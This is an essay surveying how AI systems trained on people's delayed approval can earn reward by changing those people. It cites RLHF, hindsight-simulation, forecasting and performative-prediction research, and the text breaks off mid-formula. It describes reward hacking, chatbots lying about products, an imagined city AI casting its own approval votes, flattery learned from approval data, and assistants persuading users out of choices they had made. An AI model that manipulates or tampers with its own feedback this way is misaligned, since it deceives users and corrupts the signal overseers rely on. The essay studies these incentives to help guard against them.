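# Rewarding AI for what people will later endorse, when the AI can change what they endorse

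## The reward signal and its flaw

Developers train many AI systems on human approval. People rate a system's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they rate highly more common. People usually give their ratings right away, but they can also give them a month or a year later. Later ratings are better informed, because people know how things turned out and have had time to think. But by then the system's output may have changed the people giving them. If the changed people approve more often, training rewards the system for changing them.

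### Reward, policy and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives the simple example of chess, where the reward stays at zero until the game ends and is then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, a draw or a loss. The system's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action, so the policy is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt.

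A program can check who won a game of chess, whether the answer to many mathematics problems is correct, and whether a piece of code works. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field, point out that automatic rewards based on such checks work only where something outside the model can verify the output, and that even there they miss qualities such as tone and helpfulness. Plenty of paid work has no such check. Bansal, Edke and Amer (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, train systems that rewrite search queries over financial documents. Only subject-matter experts, who are scarce, can judge these rewrites, and their judgments are a matter of degree. Advice on a career or a marriage is even less suited to automatic marking.

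Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts people where the checker would be. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own responses. In one comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that. From a large set of such comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, fitted so that the gap between two scores yields the chance that a person prefers one to the other:

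P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives a response about a 73% chance. In the last step, developers train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty, weighted by a number τ, for drifting away from the model they started with. They need the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model trained hard to score well tends to produce responses whose scores are too high. This is usually called reward hacking.

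### Why wait for the verdict

An annotator who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will work out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters with 200 people in a mock online shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

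Two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell from 3.74 to 2.65, and its regret rate, the share of buyers who would return the item, was 0.64. The other chatbot, trained on feedback given only after a simulation had shown the outcome, scored 3.69 at first and 3.71 later, with a regret rate of 0.23.

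This is strong evidence that waiting for a later verdict corrects mistaken expectations when the person's standard does not change. The evidence is limited to that case because the experimenters gave each participant a requirement, so the chatbot could mislead people about televisions but could hardly change what they were supposed to want. Liang and colleagues also hold the person's preferences constant in their mathematics.

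The appeal goes beyond shopping. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith contrast people's short-term interest with their long-term wellbeing. They count reliance on the model as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it. This is a written standard, and nobody collects people's actual verdicts on reflection. To turn it into a training signal, a developer has to define endorsement as a person's approval of something, given at a stated time and under stated conditions. The developer also has to choose a judge, the person or group whose later verdict settles the reward, and a moment of resolution, when the developer collects the verdict and computes the reward.

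### Three arrangements

Developers can put a later verdict to work in three ways, and an output reaches the judge differently in each.

A system can be scored on how accurately it predicts the probability that a judge will approve. If no one sees the forecast until the judge has decided, it cannot influence the judge. If the judge reads it, the forecast also acts as persuasion, since "nine in ten people like you are glad they did this" is an argument for doing it. The forecast can also have an indirect influence when a company uses it to decide what to show people. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a performative prediction. It can still be accurate if it matches the probability that results from making it, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

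A policy can be rewarded directly with the verdict a judge gives after living with the results of its advice or actions. Because the judge reads the policy's output, anything in that output could influence the verdict. If the judge keeps using the assistant daily until giving the verdict a year later, the conversations in between can influence it too.

Waiting a year for each reward is slow, so a developer may train a predictor on past verdicts and reward the policy with its forecasts instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a fast version of this at Meta. Their predictor estimates the chance that a user will put a heart on a chatbot's message. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. They then used it as a reward. In a live test, the version with the most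 weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

Such a policy can train without anyone reading its outputs, but it can still learn to influence people through the predictor's training data. If flattered users approved more often in the past, an accurate predictor gives flattery a high score, the policy learns to flatter, and the flattery reaches people once the product ships. The policy can also learn from the predictor's mistakes. Han and colleagues found that optimizing too hard for the heart score produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Predicted approval can even rise without actual approval rising. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of a social chatbot, a reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

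Better data can reduce measurement errors of this kind. Even if people's later verdicts were measured perfectly, the AI could still earn reward by changing those verdicts.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a user who plays in an amateur orchestra and has a demanding new job asks an assistant how to fit the two together. The user has ruled out leaving the orchestra. A year later the developer asks the user whether the assistant's help was good, and the reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

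The assistant can give plain advice about managing both. Some users who follow it wear themselves out, and a year later 70% of users endorse the help. Or the assistant can work on the user over some weeks until the user gives up the orchestra. Most of those who leave find other uses for their evenings and come to think of the orchestra as a phase, and 90% endorse what the assistant did.

| What the assistant does | Chance of endorsement a year later | Expected reward |
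|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuasion towards the option the user now rejects | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A policy that maximises expected reward persuades users to say yes. The users who say yes mean it, the developer records their answers correctly, and the assistant need not have lied. The reward depends only on the user's judgment at the end, so their initial refusal doesn't affect it. This objective has an influence incentive, meaning that every best policy under it changes the judge, compared with what would have happened without the system.

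More accurate forecasting would not help. A perfect predictor would forecast 0.7 and 0.9, so a policy rewarded by its forecasts would still gain 0.2 by persuading. The drift penalty in RLHF weakens the incentive to persuade but doesn't remove it. Under a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of persuading by e^(0.2/τ). If the starting model persuades in one conversation out of a hundred, the trained model does so in about seven when τ is 0.1 and in more than ninety-nine when τ is 0.02.

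Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which also develops a formal model in which a person's reward function can change. In the example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health does that better than reminding her of them, so it soothes her and supports her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying. Carroll and colleagues see a real appeal in judging in retrospect, because people's wants and evaluations tend to become more refined with time, but they object that it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence the person who will do the judging.

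### Four channels of influence

An output can change the sincere verdict it receives by affecting what the judge believes, prefers, or sees, or who is asked to judge and when.

Waiting works best when the AI has changed people's beliefs, because later events can show that a belief is false. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot said that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't, which a customer will discover after taking one home. But waiting doesn't correct beliefs that no event will ever contradict. Everitt and Hutter imagine a robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds. It tells its owner that people who ask for rocks will live in luxury in the afterlife, so the owner asks for rocks.

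A judge can also have all the facts right and want something different from before. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, which they mark as possibly real, a social network gradually wears down a user's intellectual integrity until the user likes what the site serves. Such a change is hard to detect from usage records. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) draws on research into media habits, which describes how people choose content that suits their interests and how that content then changes those interests. This process does not always escalate, but it means that a repeated choice is weak evidence of a fixed preference, and that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.

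The later judgment also depends on what the judge sees and how it is presented. In the mock shop, people who bought nothing learned nothing more about the products before their second rating, so if a chatbot had talked customers out of good purchases, they would have judged it without ever finding out. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes a person's preferences and beliefs from the "interaction structure", meaning how a system presents information, frames options or asks for a response. It cites a finding by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the probabilities are identical. An assistant that writes the summary its user relies on to judge the year could influence the judgment in the same way.

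The last channel changes whose answers count without changing the people themselves. In a toy world that Everitt and Hutter describe, a system can learn what its user wants from an expert, who answers correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. It usually earns more reward by visiting the fool. Real feedback is selective too. In the data that Han and colleagues used, about 0.1% of messages had a heart, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. People who have abandoned a product in disgust rarely fill in its survey. Hunger, arousal and scarcity also shift what people find desirable, according to research that Kanwal and Tran review, so a system that can choose when to survey people has some control over the result.

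### Influence is different from a false record

Everitt and Hutter also describe AIgov, an imaginary system that runs a city according to preferences that residents submit online. AIgov discovers that it can submit preferences itself, and soon approves all of its own actions. In a cruder case, a robot gets feedback from a button on its head and learns to press it by banging its head against a wall.

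Both systems falsify the record so that it shows approval no person gave. In the orchestra example, the record is true. A rough test for telling these cases apart is to ask the judge again, away from the system. AIgov's residents would deny having voted, while the former violinist would repeat the answer. Everitt and Hutter also imagine a drug that makes people approve of anything. By this test, the drug counts as influence for as long as it lasts, because people under its effect would repeat their approval.

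Everitt and Hutter treat all these cases as feedback tampering, because in each the system shapes the data that trains its own reward. However, the cases need different defences. Identity checks, signed votes and audits would stop AIgov but would not help the violinist, whose vote would pass them all.

### When the change is the point

The obvious remedy, forbidding the system to change the person who judges it, would also rule out changes that people often want. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main thing an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot has to offer. A literature course that left its students' tastes unchanged would be a poor one. Kanwal and Tran add public health, where anti-smoking campaigns set out to alter what people want. They also report from their own earlier research that correcting students' mistaken folk theories about learning changed the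 students' educational preferences.

The invented numbers fit these cases equally well. Suppose the user is afraid of flying and refuses to go near an airport. A year later, 70% of such users would endorse plain advice about trains, and 90% would endorse having been patiently persuaded to try exposure therapy, which they rejected at first. Most people would want the assistant to persuade this user. The table would have the same two rows and figures as it did for the violinist, so a reward computed from those figures cannot treat the two users differently.

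A person's later endorsement can't establish whether a changed preference should count, so that requires a separate standard. Kanwal and Tran ask that a person approve of a course of events from the standpoint of their final preferences, but they also limit how far and how fast a system may change those preferences. For the baseline this limit needs, they suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's current path already involves addiction or discrimination. Developers can't avoid the problem by just asking people what they want, because people form many of their preferences while answering.

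## How people's later verdicts become a training signal

A careful verdict can take hours of research or a year of living with the result, and training a language model takes thousands of verdicts. To work around this, developers can have forecasters predict what the judge would say, and ask the judge about only a small sample. Or they can simulate the consequences of an output and ask for a verdict on those straight away.

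### Forecasting a judge who checks a few items

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting software, described the first method in 2018 and called it prediction-augmented evaluation. Suppose a reviewer gives research papers marks out of ten, and everyone trusts the marks, but there are far more papers than one person can read. Forecasters look at 100 papers and estimate how likely each paper is to get each mark. The organiser then picks ten papers at random, the reviewer marks them, and the forecasters earn points for how well they predicted those marks. Readers use the forecasts for the other ninety papers. Since the reviewer now reads a tenth as many papers, they can spend forty hours on each instead of four.

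The points have to follow a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which honesty is best, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A common choice for yes-or-no questions uses the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If the forecaster states a probability p, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is 1 − (p − y)². A forecaster who believes the true probability is π expects to earn

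1 − π(1 − p)² − (1 − π)p²

The slope of this in p is 2(π − p), so the reward rises until p reaches π and then falls, which makes the honest forecast, p = π, the best one.

Random checking doesn't change this. If the judge checks each item with probability c, and unchecked items earn no reward, the expected reward is c times the expression above, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change where the maximum is. Forecasters also can't save effort for the items that will count, because they don't know which those are. A judge who needs 45 minutes per item can check eight in six hours, however many the forecasters cover.

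The forecasters' work and the organiser's bill still grow with the number of items. Each item takes as much research as before, but the expected payment for it has shrunk by the factor c, so the organiser has to pay 1/c times as much for each checked item to keep people working. A machine forecaster can train on the checked items alone. Dividing their scores by c gives, on average, the total that checking every item would have given, though the estimate gets noisier as fewer items are checked.

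If the judge picks the items whose forecasts look doubtful, the forecast affects the chance of a check. Under the reward above, only checked items earn a reward, and nearly all of them do, so a forecaster could gain by stating whatever attracts the judge's attention.

### The Van Nostrand experiment

In 2019 a group tried the method on Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims of nonfiction books, and described the results in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* and a companion post. Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One of the ten was that Britain's legal climate before the Industrial Revolution was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded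 a first guess. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, giving a probability distribution over her possible answers. She then spent six hours researching claims drawn at random and finished eight.

The organisers recruited nineteen forecasters from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. They paid each forecaster a base fee plus an amount proportional to how far that person beat the group's combined forecast. They later repeated the exercise with online crowdworkers.

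The mailing-list group's average forecast scored −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect, roughly the score for giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses and the crowdworkers' forecasts both scored about −4, which is like giving it 5%. The crowdworkers put in less effort and worked under several disadvantages, so their result is weak evidence about whether strangers could do this job.

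The forecasts were accurate but expensive. Using all nineteen people cost an estimated 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, and the organisers calculated that, per unit of resources, the forecasters reduced uncertainty only 72% as much as she did. On those figures, the method makes sense only when the judge has no more time or forecasts become cheaper. Collecting fewer predictions could have lowered the cost even here, because the first two on each question produced most of the improvement.

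The experiment involved only one judge and one book, and the organisers describe their work as an exploration with no highly robust results. In two smaller trials they ran earlier, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, the forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly. The experiment shows that people can sometimes predict a careful judge well, but not that they usually can.

The organisers acknowledge that their payment rule discouraged forecasters from sharing useful facts. Forecasters earned money by beating the group, so anyone who shared one improved the group's forecast and lost money. A reader of the post raised the more serious objection that forecasters who think the judge is biased can't earn anything by saying so. The money goes to whoever matches the judge's conclusion, bias included, and an AI trained on the same payments would learn to reproduce the judge's mistakes.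 The organisers suggest also asking forecasters for their own opinion, because someone who predicts the judge well and still disagrees may know something the judge doesn't.

### When the judge reads the forecasts

Before reaching her conclusions, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments. The organisers had removed predictions and opinions from these but kept facts and sources. For example, one forecaster had written that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarchy and strengthened the merchants. Van Nostrand saw the historical points but not the forecaster's judgment of the claim. Once she had settled on an answer, she could read everything and change her mind, but she never did.

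This is good evidence that the forecasters' numbers didn't sway her, but she had already seen their evidence. The forecasters may therefore have been accurate partly because they supplied the material she reasoned from, which the organisers call a "self-fulfilling prophecy". To measure this effect, the organisers proposed a rerun on questions with known answers, with the comments hidden. A forecaster paid for matching the judge has a reason to write comments that bring the judge closer to the forecast.

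*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* describes a version with a much longer delay. Forecasters predict what a trusted judge will say in ten years about a question such as how much a policy added to GDP between 2020 and 2030. They post their reasoning as they go, and the judge reads all of it at the end of the ten years. The judge can then stop or do more research. If the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, their current forecast already equals the average verdict the judge would reach after more research.

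Some invented numbers show why forecasters would want the judge to stop researching a claim, even when everyone else would learn from the research. Suppose the forecasters put the chance that the claim is true at 70%. A judge who only reads their comments will also say 70%, so the forecast matches the verdict exactly. Further research would take the judge to 95% with probability two thirds, or to 20% with probability one third. The judge's average estimate is still 70%, but the forecast is now off in both cases, with an expected squared error of 0.125.

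The post partly sides with the forecasters, who would rather the judge did no independent research. It recommends that the judge learn roughly what the forecasters knew and check that they were calibrated, since forecasters can usually do the research with less effort. That is sensible if they reported everything they found. But a judge who knows only what the forecasters chose to write will tend to agree with a well-argued mistake, and can't detect a fact that all of them left out. To catch these problems, the judge has to independently research at least a few of the questions, chosen at random.

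### Training machines to forecast

The first attempts to have machines predict people's considered judgments did badly. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) noted that a person's quick reaction is easy to collect and often resembles their considered view. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions required rough estimation, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others asked whether a politician's statement was true. On the estimation questions, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next minute and again over three more minutes. Algorithms then had to predict the final answers. In some tests, the researchers first removed most of the slow judgments from the training data.

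On the estimation questions, predicting 50% every time gave an average squared error of 0.138, and the best algorithm reduced this to 0.098. On political statements, it reduced the error from 0.137 to 0.123. But that algorithm used only other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't predict answers to a question nobody had answered yet. Evans and colleagues say the algorithms didn't do better because people's slow answers differed too little from their quick ones, and because fewer than 2,500 questions of each type were too few for the algorithms to learn what made a question hard.

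Language models can use the wording of a new question and look up evidence on it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on what will happen. All the events were settled after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results. For each event, the model searched a news archive that stopped at a chosen date, gave a probability for each outcome, and earned a reward based on the Brier score. The researchers repeated this at several dates per event, so one outcome supplied several rewards. On new events, the model's first choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Its error fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on a version of the Brier score where spreading probability evenly over the outcomes gives 0.771.

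Ye and colleagues also found that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training algorithm can spoil it. A popular algorithm called GRPO has the model make several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless. The division pulls the model's forecast towards probabilities proportional to

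q(k) / σ(k)

where q(k) is the true chance of outcome k and σ(k) is how much the group's rewards vary when k happens. If an event has an 80% chance, and rewards vary twice as much when it fails to happen, the target becomes 0.8 to 0.1, or about 89%. The model would learn to be overconfident under a rule that rewards honesty. Ye and colleagues dropped the division, and their forecasts improved, while the share of correct first choices hardly changed.

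Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on 2,113 yes-or-no Polymarket questions with the reward given earlier, 1 − (p − y)². Its average squared error on 265 new questions was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the running cost. But answering 50% to every question would have scored better, at 0.25. The questions were hard, chosen because bettors were still undecided, and the researchers hid the betting odds, which scored 0.189. Training did help the model express its uncertainty, reducing the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128. These results are still some way from showing that a model can predict what a person will think in a year.

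The outcomes in both studies had already happened, so no forecast made in training could change them. The same would be true of a predictor trained on old verdicts. But once people read its forecasts, or someone uses them to train a policy, the forecasts can affect the verdicts they predict.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, went on to that second step, treating citations, which take years to arrive, as the research community's verdict on a paper. From 2.1 million papers they built 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, and trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The larger version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after the training period. They then used Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes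 a follow-up. Thinker produces a group of ideas, Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of the other ideas that it beats.

The reward is only as good as Judge's predictions about ideas unlike those it trained on. The evaluation of Thinker compares the predicted impact of its ideas with that of the untrained model's ideas, so it can't show whether researchers will cite them. Citations also follow fashion. If many researchers took their projects from such a system, its proposals could change what researchers in the field think is worth citing, and later versions would train on the resulting citations.

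### Judging after the consequences

Forecasting replaces most of the judge's verdicts with predictions, whereas hindsight simulation still collects the verdicts but shows the judge a simulated outcome instead of waiting for the real one. Liang and colleagues developed hindsight simulation to train the better of the two shop chatbots described earlier, and they showed mathematically what it corrects.

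They measure how well things go for a person by adding up the rewards the person gets over time, with later rewards counting for less. What counts as a reward depends on the person's preferences, w. Let EU(s; w) be the total to expect if the world is in state s, given what the person is likely to do next. After talking to a chatbot, the person has beliefs b about the state of the world. The foresight value is the total the person expects on those beliefs:

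foresight value = average of EU(s; w) over states s drawn from b

The hindsight value uses the beliefs m of a separate world model, a program that simulates what happens next:

hindsight value = average of EU(s; w) over states s drawn from m

Suppose a customer buys a television that is worth +1 to them if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. The television lacks 8K, but the chatbot has made them 90% sure that it has it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The world model has the real specifications, so the hindsight value is −1. A more convincing lie would raise the foresight value but wouldn't change the hindsight value.

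In training, a language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. It talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy at each. The world model's output then shows whether each purchase meets the requirement, and the simulated customer picks the shop that gave better service only after receiving this result. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice they studied and trained the chatbot on them. To test the simulated customer, they gave each of ten scenarios to thirty real people. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the model.

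Simulated consequences can stand in for real ones because the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by making false claims. Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing their large world model with the small model they were training. They measured the result by true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With one training algorithm, average true utility was −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with the large world model. The small model's rougher simulations worked nearly as well, giving an average of 0.12.

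This protection is incomplete because the simulated outcome still depends on what the customer buys, even though it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the world model wrongly assumed that cheap televisions last for ever, a chatbot could earn reward by steering everyone towards them. The shop experiment didn't test for this, because its world model only had to look up a feature in a list. Evaluating career advice would require simulating years of someone's life, which would leave room for many more such errors.

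In the study with 200 people, true utility separated the two chatbots as clearly as the later ratings did:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers with regrets | 0.64 | 0.23 |

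The negative utility means that customers of the first chatbot would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between these customers' first ratings and their true utility, but they did find one for the second chatbot. So hindsight training also made people's immediate impressions a better guide to how things would turn out.

The trained chatbot could still mislead by omission. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because the simulation then revealed only whether the racks were adjustable, which they were. Liang and colleagues also tried showing the simulated customer the facts about every option, which would expose the omission. In real life,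 though, people seldom find out how the choice they didn't make would have gone.

### Real hindsight

Collecting verdicts on real consequences is possible but slow. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Over two weeks, eight people had 182 recorded conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. At that rate, they would need more than five years to give as many verdicts as the 10,000 that Liang and colleagues simulated.

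The second ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. People said they had changed their minds after checking other sources or going back over their options. The direction is consistent with the shop experiment, but the evidence is weak. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and people rated six qualities in the extension. By chance alone, at least one of six independent tests would produce a p-value that low about a quarter of the time. The extension also doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice led to the booking. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on their data, and they leave open which of a person's two ratings is correct.

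Even a real verdict covers only the consequences so far. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a judge can miss by stopping early. If each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, events after the first year can make up about a quarter of the largest possible difference between two policies. Events after the third year can make up about 2%. By this argument, waiting longer always brings the verdict closer to the truth.

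The argument depends on the person's preferences staying the same. The foresight and hindsight values above both contain the same w, and nothing the chatbot does can alter it. So the method guards against false expectations but not against changed preferences, and a longer wait gives an assistant more time to change them.

A more accurate simulation wouldn't solve this. If the world model correctly predicted how the amateur violinist would feel a year after giving up the orchestra, persuasion would earn the same reward as under the real survey. The developer could instead tell the simulated user to keep their original preferences throughout. That would remove the reward for talking the violinist out of the orchestra, but it would also judge the frightened flyer's therapy by the standards of the person who had refused it.

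## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists have long worried that a published forecast could change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, traces this worry back to Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory. In 1928 Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast the economy, because people act on forecasts from respected sources and their actions change the result. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general.

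### When a public forecast can be right

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction of a price could still come true. Simon asked the same about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. All three concluded that an accurate public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

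For a judge who will say yes or no, the reaction function f gives the true probability of a yes, f(p), once the judge has read the forecast p. An accurate forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p. At least one exists if f is continuous, meaning its graph has no breaks. The graph fits in a square, with forecasts from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probabilities from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts are accurate where the graph meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it, so an unbroken graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

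This works whether forecasts tend to fulfil or to defeat themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. In the readmission example, f falls as p rises, so its graph can cross the diagonal only once. In the treatment withdrawal example, f rises with p, and there may be several accurate forecasts with very different consequences.

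So Morgenstern was wrong that a public forecast can never be accurate. But the 1954 argument doesn't show how to find the accurate forecast, or give a forecaster any reason to announce it.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question into machine learning, in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They describe a model by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the data that people generate once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about:

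PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Testing this requires letting each model change people in its own way and then comparing the results. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model brought about. One can test this by holding that data fixed and trying other models on it.

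When the model is just a single forecast p and the loss is squared error, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Once people have reacted to p, the true probability is f(p), and the best forecast for that probability is f(p) itself. The optimal forecast is the one that minimises

E(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

and this may be a different number.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can check for stability much more easily than for optimality. To test for stability, they collect data after releasing a model, retrain on those data, and see whether the model changes. The data don't show how people would have responded to a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

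Retraining is also the usual way to reach a stable point. For a single forecast, each round replaces p with f(p). Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a single forecast under squared error, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepest slope of f. The condition then requires that moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the truth by less than one point.

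If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the event is certain whenever the forecast is below a half and impossible otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The reaction function jumps from 1 to 0 at a half, so it never equals the forecast and has no fixed point.

The theory also assumes that people always react the same way to the same forecast, whatever came before. That may be reasonable for drivers who check a traffic forecast each morning, but it is doubtful for a judge whose standards have shifted after a year of reading an assistant's forecasts.

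### The accurate forecast can score worst

Suppose an app tells its users how likely they are to endorse its advice a year from now, and their reaction function, with invented numbers, is

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the app announces 0, then 20% endorse the advice, and if it announces 1, then 80% do. The only accurate forecast is 0.5. The slope is 0.6, so retraining finds it: starting from 0.9, the forecasts go to 0.74, 0.644, 0.586 and on towards 0.5. The expected squared error works out as

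E(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

| Forecast | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast has the largest expected error of all. To see why, split the error into two parts:

E(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The first part is the forecast's inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probability, and it is greatest when users are evenly divided. Announcing 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0 for inaccuracy and 0.25 for uncertainty. Announcing 1 incurs a penalty of 0.04 for inaccuracy but only 0.16 for uncertainty, because most users then agree.

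The two best forecasts in the table tie, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering users toward endorsing the advice rather than rejecting it. A slight lean among the users breaks the tie. If f were 0.21 + 0.6p, announcing 1 would give a loss of 0.19 and announcing 0 a loss of 0.21, so the forecaster would announce 1 and push users toward endorsement. If f were 0.19 + 0.6p, it would announce 0 and push them toward rejection.

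Perdomo and colleagues prove that performative risk can have this shape, with its best values at the extremes, even when the loss is well behaved and retraining converges. For a straight-line reaction function, the risk has this shape whenever the slope is above one half. They also prove that stable and optimal models can't be further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. In the example, this limit is 0.6 and the real gap is 0.5, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is weak when people are this suggestible.

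The forecaster exaggerates less when people are less suggestible. If f(p) = 0.5 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 62.5%, but the best-scoring forecast is about 67%, which makes the true probability about 63%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of predicting well, which they call learning and steering. If φ is the model in use now, the performative risk of a new model θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

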